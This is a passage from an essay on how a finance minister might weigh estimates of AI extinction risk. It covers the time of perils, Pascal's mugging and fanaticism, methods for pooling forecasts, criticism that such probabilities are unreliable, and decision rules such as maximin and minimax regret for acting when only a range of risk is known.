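Simulated minds are a better reply, because nobody would have to travel. By Bostrom's figures, computers powered by a single star could run about 10²⁵ minds. If people built such computers around the Sun within a century or two, humanity would have a good chance of surviving until then even at 20% risk per century, and the stakes would be astronomical again. Thorstad's growth models don't allow for a jump like this. In the journal version, *High risk, low reward* (2023), he considers faster growth but calls indefinite exponential growth implausible. That criticism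 is fair, but a single enormous jump would be enough for Bostrom's argument.

### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who think the risk is high also think it is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that begins when a civilisation invents technology powerful enough to destroy it and ends if the civilisation learns to control that technology. Thorstad's formula for this case has a small term for the dangerous centuries and a potentially huge one for the safe centuries afterwards:

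*f × r × chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period × value of the safe future*

The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes. The value is measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
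| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* uses an example to explain why a long dangerous period makes reducing the risk less valuable. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, should spend a great deal on getting through it. If she faces the same chance every day for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

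A high estimate therefore supports a claim of huge stakes only if the risk will soon fall sharply. In that case, *r* no longer cancels out, and the value of reducing the risk depends on which survey we use. If the danger is confined to this century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much under the experts' 3% estimate as under the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting together. But a country with 5% of the world's population already has a twentieth as many people to protect as a united world would. Thorstad argues that unity could therefore make reducing the risk at most 20 times as important to a country of that size or larger, which is far too little to bring about the fall. Settling other planets would protect humanity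 from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe from every cause. A colony on Mars probably wouldn't be safe from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad's favourite argument for a fall in risk comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who adapts a model by Jones. As in Jones's model, survival matters more to people as they get richer, so a rich society should spend more and more on safety. Aschenbrenner shows that this spending can push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also aim them at it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount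 on safety, though each country would rather let others pay.

He leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which matters most for the minister, because it raises too many questions for one paper. If the main danger comes from the first systems that can overpower humanity, people face it once, and a system that stayed under control might then help prevent other catastrophes. It might also help someone design new weapons. AI risk would plausibly fall after a successful transition, but it is much less plausible that the total risk from all causes would stay below one in 10,000 per century for thousands of centuries.

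But an expected-value calculation doesn't require her to believe it. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to a future in which extinction risk is 20% per century for two centuries, then falls to one in a billion per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 160,000 centuries in expectation, even if the other 99% of her probability contributes nothing. If 1% seems too high, a longer future can make up for a lower probability.

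### Pascal's mugging

This is the problem of fanaticism, in which someone who maximises expected value can always be drawn to a smaller probability if the prize is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, invented a well-known example that Bostrom turned into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, which quotes the dialogue, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On average, Pascal would give up one happy day and gain 100, so he should hand over the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

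Balfour updates the story in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger doesn't need magic to make his case, because everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. With 10²³ lives at stake, a one in 10²⁰ chance that the pint prevents extinction would be worth 1,000 lives.

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Choosing the highest expected value works well for someone who faces the same bet many times, because the results average out. Monton argues that a person lives only once and won't repeat a bet with so small a chance often enough to have a real prospect of winning.

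Wilkinson replies in *In defence of fanaticism* that this may be sound advice for planning one's own life, but that how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, so the long shots that succeed can make up for those that fail. This reply is weaker for extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once and a success elsewhere can't make up for it.

It is also hard to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Suppose the minister sets the threshold at one in a million. The superforecasters' 0.38% is far above it. But spread evenly over the days until 2100, it is about 1 in 7.5 million per day, so she could dismiss every possible date of extinction and conclude that there is no risk. Cibinel, in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), argues more generally that some lotteries consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore. Anyone with a threshold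 needs a way to tell these lotteries from the mugger's offer, and Cibinel argues that some ways of doing so bring fanaticism back.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) suggest a better rule: ignoring only the most extreme results at either end of the range. That would stop the minister from dividing the risk by date. But under this rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

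They also show that any alternative to fanaticism has a drawback. In their example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its current value, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living any longer is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

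If she should accept every trade, and a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement, then she should swap a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, which is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. She can avoid it by refusing a trade somewhere, even though the prize could be as large as she likes and the extra risk is tiny. They call this timidity. The remaining option is to deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C must be better than A.

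Wilkinson thinks refusing to act on a tiny probability of an enormous loss is worse than acting on it. One reason to refuse is that there is a limit to how good things can get. But then the value of an extra life depends on how close the world already is to that limit, which depends in part on how many good lives people led in ancient Egypt. A minister who accepted such a limit might therefore need to know about ancient Egypt to set her AI budget. Wilkinson also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, because people often treat such probabilities as zero. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

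Those results are a good reason to distrust intuition about a 1% chance, but a weaker reason to distrust it about a chance of one in 10²⁰, which it may be sensible to ignore. Fanaticism is also an unreliable argument for AI safety. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite one. Wilkinson's own example is speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatical minister would have to prioritize that research over AI safety if AI safety offered only a finite benefit.

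### Whether AI risk is a long shot

None of this would matter much to a minister who accepted either the experts' estimate or the superforecasters'. An American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years is about 0.1%, and wearing a seat belt to reduce that risk isn't considered fanatical. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about half that risk per decade, and the experts' 3% is about four times as high. A programme that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would have a 1 in 2,600 chance of preventing extinction on the lower estimate and a 1 in 330 chance on the higher one. Either chance is large enough to justify spending, even if we count only the benefit to people alive today.

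One person's donation might have only a one-in-billions chance of making the difference. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working on such causes is not fundamentally different from voting, where one ballot almost never decides the result. This is a good reply when many small contributions add up to a substantial chance of success, such as 0.38%, but not when everyone's efforts together have only a minute chance of achieving anything.

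If the risk of extinction from AI were 1 in 10 million, a programme that removed a tenth of it would have a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. In a country of 50 million people, that is half an expected death avoided, worth $5 million if each life is valued at $10 million. That might justify funding a few researchers. To justify spending billions, a minister would have to count the astronomical number of people who might live in the future and be willing to act on very small probabilities. She would also have to be sure that the programme didn't have an equally small chance of causing extinction, which nobody could check.

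## The case for combining the estimates into one

A minister who can't tell whether the superforecasters, the AI experts or the safety leaders are right can weight each group's estimate by how much she trusts that group. She can then act on the combined estimate instead of picking one group.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% is the right probability, a 30% chance that the experts' 3% is, and a 20% chance that the safety leaders' 25% is. By "right" she means the probability that someone who had read all the evidence correctly would give. Her own probability is then:

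*(0.5 × 0.38%) + (0.3 × 3%) + (0.2 × 25%) = 6.1%*

This is a weighted arithmetic mean, with her confidence in each source as the weights. None of the groups puts the risk at 6.1%, but that figure follows from her beliefs about them, so she would contradict those beliefs if she acted on any other number.

Calculating expected value leads to the same weighted average. The earlier programme that cut the risk by a tenth was worth $190 billion on the superforecasters' estimate and $1.5 trillion on the experts'. On the safety leaders' estimate it would be worth $12.5 trillion. Weighting those benefits by 50%, 30% and 20% gives about $3 trillion, the same as she would get by using the average risk of 6.1%. More than four-fifths of that total comes from the safety leaders' estimate, although she gives it a weight of only 20%.

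The two calculations match only because the benefit is proportional to the risk. If the safety leaders are right, that may be because advanced AI is very hard to control, and the programme might then remove only a hundredth of the risk. Its expected benefit would be about $800 billion. Averaging the risks first also fails in Thorstad's model, where a constant risk of 20% per century makes survival worth five centuries and a risk of 0.2% makes it worth 500. Someone who thinks the two risks equally likely should value survival at about 250 centuries, but averaging them first would give a risk of 10.1% and a value of only ten centuries. The safest method is to calculate the benefit under each estimate and then average the benefits.

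### What each formula assumes

People who combine forecasts also use the median and the geometric mean of odds. For the geometric mean of three estimates, she would convert each probability to odds (3% is 3 to 97, or about 0.031), multiply the three, take the cube root, and convert the result back to a probability. The table shows the results with the three groups weighted equally, and then with an imaginary fourth source added that puts the risk at one in ten million. The safety leaders' 25% includes disempowerment, so the results only illustrate the arithmetic.

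| Formula | 0.38%, 3% and 25% | With one in ten million added |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Median | 3% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | 0.14% |

The safety leaders' estimate accounts for almost nine-tenths of the arithmetic mean of 9.5%. Including the fourth source lowers the mean by a quarter, and an estimate of one in a trillion from that source would have lowered it by about the same amount. A respondent who wanted a bigger safety budget could exploit the mean's sensitivity to high estimates by answering 100%.

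A single estimate close to zero can dominate the geometric mean of odds. Including the fourth source cuts the result to less than a twentieth of its previous value, and an estimate of exactly zero would cut it to zero. Seven of the tournament's participants gave zero, so pooling their forecasts this way would require first dropping or altering those answers. The median, by contrast, would stay at 3% even if the safety leaders raised their estimate from 25% to 90%.

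*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean as a rough rule for decisions. (Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.) If one expert puts an important risk at 3% and another puts it at 0.01%, it matters a great deal whether the first has a good reason for such a high figure, and much less whether the second should have written 0.0000001%.

A reader objected to averaging with the example of a lottery. Nine people put a ticket's chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100, and the ticket looks like a bargain. Someone replied with a different question, whether you will catch a virus with a certain genetic sequence in the next 12 months. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that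 causes Covid-19, and answers 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, and we need background knowledge to see that the tenth person is a fool about the lottery but the best informed about the virus.

If the minister thinks the safety leaders resemble the lottery player, she should give their estimates a low weight. A formula that automatically shrinks high estimates would have a similar effect, but it would hide her reason for discounting them.

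The geometric mean can also change an estimate that everyone agrees on. Suppose two forecasters both put extinction from AI at 3%. One divides this into 2% from loss of control and 1% from misuse, and the other does the reverse. If the minister takes the geometric mean for each route separately and rescales the results so that all the possibilities add up to 100%, she gets a total of 2.8%. The arithmetic mean gives 3% however she divides the question. Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar example about rain in *Opinion Pooling* (2025).

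### When the sources have different evidence

Averaging makes sense if one source is right and the others have nothing to add, but it goes wrong if each has different evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower her confidence to 96.5%, but the colleague's opinion should surely raise it.

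*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that when people start from the same probability and then see independent evidence, the correct method is to multiply their odds and adjust for the starting probability. The result can lie outside the range of the estimates, and it depends heavily on the starting probability. If the three groups began at 50%, the combined probability is about 1 in 25,000, because even the safety leaders have seen evidence against extinction. If they began at 1%, the combined probability is 28%, because the safety leaders have seen strong evidence for extinction.

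Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that arithmetic averaging can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. They prefer the geometric mean or multiplication, depending on what information people share. Their conclusion seems too harsh on averaging in the minister's case. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging gives the correct probability when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. The tournament's participants still disagreed after months of discussion, so they probably differ mainly in how they read the same evidence, and one of those readings may be better than the others. If some participants do have private evidence, the minister would do better to ask them for it than to recover it from their probabilities.

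Supporters of the geometric mean point out that it gives the same answer whether people learn something before or after she combines their estimates, whereas with the arithmetic mean the order matters. In the earlier example of a laboratory result that is four times as likely in a world headed for extinction, the superforecasters' estimate rises to 1.5% and the experts' to 11%, which average 6.3%. If she averages first and then updates on the result, she gets 6.4%. But the experts considered the result slightly more likely in advance, so they have earned slightly more weight. If she adjusts the weights accordingly, both methods give 6.4%.

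### The claim that averages mislead

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist, argues that averages have led people to overestimate the danger. He surveyed 42 people from online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence, then estimated the chance of each of six steps towards a catastrophe in which the AI escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity. One step was that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and another was that a system that gained some power could extend it over everyone. The average estimates for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, which multiply to an overall risk of 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

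Bates then built thousands of artificial forecasts. For each one, he picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. More than half of the results were below 3%. The geometric mean of odds across all the results was 1.6%, which he presents as the best estimate of the risk.

Many results are low because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, so a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. If four steps have a 60% chance each and the fifth has a 10% chance, the product is 1.3%. Adding a sixth step with a 100% chance doesn't raise it.

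An expected-value calculation shouldn't use 1.6%, although Bates is right that a typical forecast can be far below the average one. If half of 1,000 planets face a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other half a 20% risk, the geometric mean of the odds implies a risk of 1.6%, or 16 lost planets. But the expected number is about 100, nearly all of them from the high-risk half. Someone who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on therefore faces a risk of about 10%, which is also roughly the arithmetic mean of Bates's own artificial forecasts.

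Even that figure may be too low, because he mixed different people's answers. Suppose an optimist gives every step a 20% chance and a pessimist gives every step 95%. Their overall estimates are about 1 in 16,000 and 74%, which average 37%. If we draw each step's probability at random from one or the other, the average falls to 3.6%, because most draws combine the two outlooks. Mixing answers this way would be reasonable if the person who was right about one step were no more likely to be right about the next. But someone who underestimates how hard it is to build a safe system may well underestimate how hard it is to stop an unsafe one. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the mean was about 17%.

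His practical advice holds up better than his headline figure. He wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In the planets example, suppose a country of 50 million people is considering a $500 billion programme that would cut the risk by a tenth. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth $10 trillion on a high-risk planet and $50 billion on a low-risk one, so at the average risk it is easily worth funding. But a study that first revealed which risk the country faced would have a 50% chance of preventing a $450 billion loss, so it would be worth up to $225 billion. The average alone can't show this, because it would be the same if both planets faced a 10% risk, and then the study would be of no use.

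### How much weight each source deserves

If the minister has no idea whom to trust, equal weights at least guarantee a better score than we should expect from a source chosen at random, as Elkin and Pettigrew explain. The score is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if extinction happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If humanity survives, the average of the three groups' estimates scores 0.009, while a randomly chosen group scores 0.021 on average. The guarantee doesn't extend to beating the best group, and in this case the average scores worse than both the superforecasters and the experts.

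Equal weight can also mean counting each group equally or counting each person equally, and neither method accounts for how much the forecasters know about AI. If the superforecasters and the AI experts each count as one source, the average of their medians is 1.7%. If each person counts equally, the average is 1.0%, because the tournament had 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts.

Philosophers have long debated whether you should give a peer's judgment the same weight as your own. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a case by David Christensen in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They are epistemic peers because they are equally good at arithmetic and have seen the same bill. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers equally likely, and neither may assume that the other slipped just because their answers differ.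 Adam Elga agrees that a disagreement by itself is no evidence that you are the better judge.

Thomas Kelly once argued that when two peers disagree, their opinions cancel out, and whoever reasoned correctly from the original evidence should keep her conclusion. He later argued that the right response depends on the strength of all the evidence, including the evidence that one of them has made a mistake. Jennifer Lackey gives an example in which moving toward the other person's view at all seems absurd. If a colleague of six years insists that 2 + 2 is not 4, you should conclude that something is wrong with him and keep believing that it is 4.

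The case for holding firm is weaker for the minister than for the forecasters, since she has no expert reasoning of her own to defend. Extinction forecasts are also much less certain than 2 + 2 = 4. So she shouldn't dismiss the safety leaders just because 25% sounds far too high, or the superforecasters just because 0.38% sounds far too low. But she doesn't have to treat the groups as peers, since the experts know more about AI and the superforecasters have a record of accuracy on other subjects.

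The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests five things a layperson can check when experts disagree: each side's arguments, support among other experts, qualifications, interests or biases, and past accuracy. Most of these help the minister only modestly. She may be unable to follow the technical arguments, though she can see whether one side answers the other's objections. The safety leaders have credentials in the subject, but they chose careers that depend on the danger being real. Researchers at AI companies have a financial interest in believing that it isn't. Past accuracy would be the best guide, but nobody has a record of predicting events like this one.

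Goldman also warns against judging a view by how many people hold it. If a guru's followers would believe whatever he told them, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. AI forecasters are more independent than that, but they read one another, and many may have started from the same few published figures, such as those in the tournament's background material.

Shared evidence causes the largest errors when a decision-maker multiplies odds. If two advisers both start at 1% and both reach 25% after reading the same report, treating them as independent will lead her to conclude that the risk is 92%, although the report supports only 25%. The geometric mean gives 25%, which is why Tammet and colleagues recommend it for sources that repeat the same evidence. The arithmetic mean also gives 25% in this example.

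Duplicates can still distort the weights in an average. If someone surveyed another group from the same circle as the safety leaders and also got 25%, counting it as a fourth source would raise the average from 9.5% to 13.3%, even if the new group had no new evidence or arguments. The minister should therefore weight independent lines of reasoning rather than surveys. To do that, she needs to know why people gave their answers, and most of the surveys didn't include that question.

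### When a group has to decide together

So far the minister has been combining other people's estimates for her own use. A cabinet or parliament may want a probability that it holds as a group, and no formula for combining estimates into a single figure has every property that such a group might want.

Suppose two ministers agree that an AI disaster and a severe pandemic are unrelated. One gives each disaster a 20% chance, so she puts the chance of both at 4%. The other gives each a 2% chance, and both 0.04%. Their estimates average 11% for each disaster and about 2% for both, but if the disasters were unrelated, an 11% chance of each would mean only a 1.2% chance of both. The averages therefore imply a connection that neither minister believes in. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a group that uses the averages but still prices the events as unrelated can accept a set of bets that is certain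 to lose money.

An individual who averages the two estimates can accept the connection. If the pandemic happened, she would have some reason to think the gloomier minister was right, and so to worry more about AI. A group would find it harder to explain why its official view contradicts something all its members believe. It can avoid this problem by keeping its members' estimates separate, but then it has no single number. Adopting the whole range between the estimates wouldn't help, because that range includes the averages.

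Averaging has an important advantage for groups whose members want the same things. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three donors who agree on what makes the world better but disagree about the facts. If all three expect one charity to do more good than another, averaging their beliefs will always favor that charity too. They cite a theorem by Philippe Mongin showing that, among formulas that produce a single probability, only weighted arithmetic means guarantee this.

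The guarantee no longer holds if the members also have different values. The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under mild conditions, a method that combines a group's beliefs and values separately can always respect the group's unanimous preferences only if it lets one member dictate the beliefs.

Suppose Anna and Ben are voting on a ten-year pause in AI development. Anna is 90% sure that companies could build superintelligence in that time without the pause, and she dreads it. Ben thinks the chance is only 10%, but he would welcome superintelligence because he hopes it would cure his illness. If companies can't build it, the pause would only stop them from expanding their data centres. That would delight Ben, who lives next to one, but Anna works in one and would lose her job. The table shows a score for what each would gain or lose from the pause.

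| | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if superintelligence is possible | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Gain if it is not | −11 | +9 | −1 |
| Probability that it is possible | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected gain from the pause | +7 | +7 | −1 |

Both vote for the pause, but a government that averages their beliefs and values would reject it. A better formula for combining the probabilities wouldn't help, since the average gain from pausing is −1 whether or not superintelligence is possible.

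Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Anna and Ben agree only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about what they want. If they learned whether superintelligence was possible, one of them would change sides. Mongin thought a government has little reason to defer to such an agreement. The example supports his view, since at least one of the two is voting for something that will make that person worse off.

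Refusing also has a drawback, because the government would be overruling every voter and could do so only by weighing one person's gains against another's losses. Overruling them is easier to defend if the government accepts what the voters say they value and sets aside only their beliefs about the facts. Anna and Ben can speak with authority about what they would gain or lose from a pause, but not about whether companies can build superintelligence.

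## The case against relying on a single probability

Combining estimates helps the finance minister only if they contain some information about the risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the estimates contain very little, and that governments shouldn't base decisions on them.

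Both oppose a government using a forecast of AI extinction to restrict what people may do, though they don't object to such forecasts as academic work and accept that people can sensibly give a probability for an event that has never happened. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, anyone would ask for the evidence first. They think forecasters of AI extinction have no good answer to the same request.

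### Past cases, models and judgement

Most risk estimates start from similar cases. A car insurer's choice of which past drivers to compare a customer with might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people could keep control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

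A good causal model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control of such an AI.

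Extrapolation can fail even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which death tolls follow a regular mathematical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation goes beyond them by another factor of ten million. A slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times lower.

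Without cases or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Beard and colleagues likewise found that every source on AI in their review relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

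A good track record is a weak reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained probability for a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there their scores barely differ. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

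Those enormous numbers depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events and none of them happened, we could be fairly sure that she was overestimating, because that would happen only about once in 23,000 times if her forecasts were right. A test like this could show that she generally exaggerates small risks, but not whether she exaggerates the risk from AI.

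Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most forecasters exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. titotal adds that people can overestimate a risk because they are trying to be humble. In his example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he answers 5%, while the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

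But titotal also lists biases that could make estimates too low, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present or avoiding frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk but decline to discuss why. They say the high estimates are the ones that need defending, because activists use them to argue for limits on people's freedom. That rule is reasonable in a political debate, but the minister can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high.

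### Reasons that citizens can inspect

People can ignore a prediction about a horse race, so whoever makes it doesn't owe them an explanation. But when a government acts on a forecast, everyone has to go along with it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government in a liberal democracy must therefore give reasons that people can examine, and must not limit their freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The companies and researchers who would lose out could fairly ask for a reason, and a median expert estimate of 3% would be a weak one.

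This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about accuracy, because it would apply even if the experts were right. But governments don't always require proof of danger before they restrict something. A company has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, and patients must wait in the meantime. Whether AI should be treated like a drug or like a book is a political question, and the minister can't settle it by deciding that the forecasts are unreliable.

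The explanation behind a number can also get lost as people repeat it. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) describes how this happened to a figure from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year in order to work out how much weight to give future generations. In a 2016 report, the Global Priorities Project, a research group, wrote that the review had "suggested" this chance. A highlighted passage in the report called it an "estimate" and concluded that a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The Atlantic put the comparison in the subtitle of an article.

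After a critic on Tumblr traced the figure to its source, the Global Priorities Project published a correction and The Atlantic rewrote its article. But the magazine's note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", ten times the original 0.1% a year. The original figure was already alarming, since it adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

A careful reader could have caught this citation mistake, and it doesn't show that surveys of people's actual beliefs are worthless. But AI estimates can lose their meaning in a similar way. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, a figure that most of the tournament's AI experts would have found high. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, and policymakers then turn those numbers back into vague fears.

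### Deciding without a number

People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. The bicycle lock in the earlier example was worth buying only if the chance of theft was above 7.5%. An owner who says the chance is unknowable and leaves the shop without a lock has made the same choice as someone who thinks it is below 7.5%, even if she has no figure in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely avoid estimates themselves. They say that a figure they would call techno-optimist is about 0.015%, a thousand times lower than Khan's. They also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but they leave the argument for this to a later instalment of the essay. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. As it stands, their claim about restrictions is another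 forecast about an unprecedented event, and the minister should ask for the same kind of evidence that they demand from others.

Hickman (2024) offers another defence of numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that they are better than words because they help people say what they expect and show how much new evidence has changed their minds. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, cites its forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for using probabilities to forecast wars, which are common and which forecasters can soon check, but it is weaker for extinction because nobody will ever be able to score those forecasts.

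In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh accepts that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction as an actuary would. But he thinks that without cost-benefit analysis, governments would have no disciplined way to consider how much they stand to lose.

Decision-makers can keep some of that discipline without choosing one probability. Economists and planners have developed several rules for people who know only a range.

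### Three rules for choosing from a range

Suppose the minister has to choose between restricting AI development and letting it proceed. She gives a future with all the benefits of AI a score of 100 and a catastrophe 0. Restricting AI would forgo benefits worth 5 points, but we assume for now that it would remove the danger completely.

| | If unrestricted AI would cause a catastrophe | If it would not |
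|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 95 | 95 |

With a single probability, the decision would be easy. Proceeding is worth 100 minus one point for every percentage point of risk, so she should restrict AI if the risk is above 5%. But suppose she knows only that the risk is between 0.1% and 25%, the estimates of a sceptical group and a concerned group that *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses to illustrate the disagreement. Proceeding is then worth anything from 75 to 99.9.

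Many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices, because if the chance of red is below half, the chance of black must be above half. This is the Ellsberg paradox, and economists call the preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

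In Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, the decision-maker calculates the expected value of each option under every probability in the range and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Under this rule, usually called maximin expected utility, the minister should restrict AI, because the lowest expected value of proceeding is 75, at a risk of 25%, while restricting is always worth 95.

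The rule makes the decision depend on the highest estimate in the range. The minister would switch to proceeding if the concerned group lowered its estimate from 25% to 4%, but nothing would change if the sceptics lowered theirs from 0.1% to one in a billion. Her decision can therefore depend on whose estimates she includes. If she used only the medians of the superforecasters and AI experts, which run from 0.38% to 3%, she would proceed. If she included every individual AI expert, some of whom thought extinction almost certain, the rule would require her to accept nearly any sacrifice to prevent it.

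Maximin resembles a strict form of the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. People who invoke the principle often ask for less than maximin requires. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautionary measures, but it leaves open what those measures should be. At a risk of 1%, the minister's restriction would cost five times as much as it was worth, but a research programme might easily be worthwhile.

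Under minimax regret, she compares how much she could lose by choosing wrongly. If the risk is 25%, proceeding gives her 75 when she could have had 95, a regret of 20 points. If the risk is 0.1%, restricting gives her 95 when she could have had 99.9, a regret of 4.9. Restricting AI has the smaller maximum regret, so by this rule she should restrict it.

Unlike maximin, this version of the rule uses both ends of the range. When there are only two options and their values change linearly with the risk, it amounts to acting on the midpoint, which here is about 12.6%. With a lower limit of 0.1%, she would restrict AI only if the upper limit was above 9.9%. Another version ignores the range and compares the outcomes themselves. Proceeding into a catastrophe would then give her 95 points of regret and restricting AI unnecessarily would give her 5, so she would restrict AI even if the risk was one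 in a billion.

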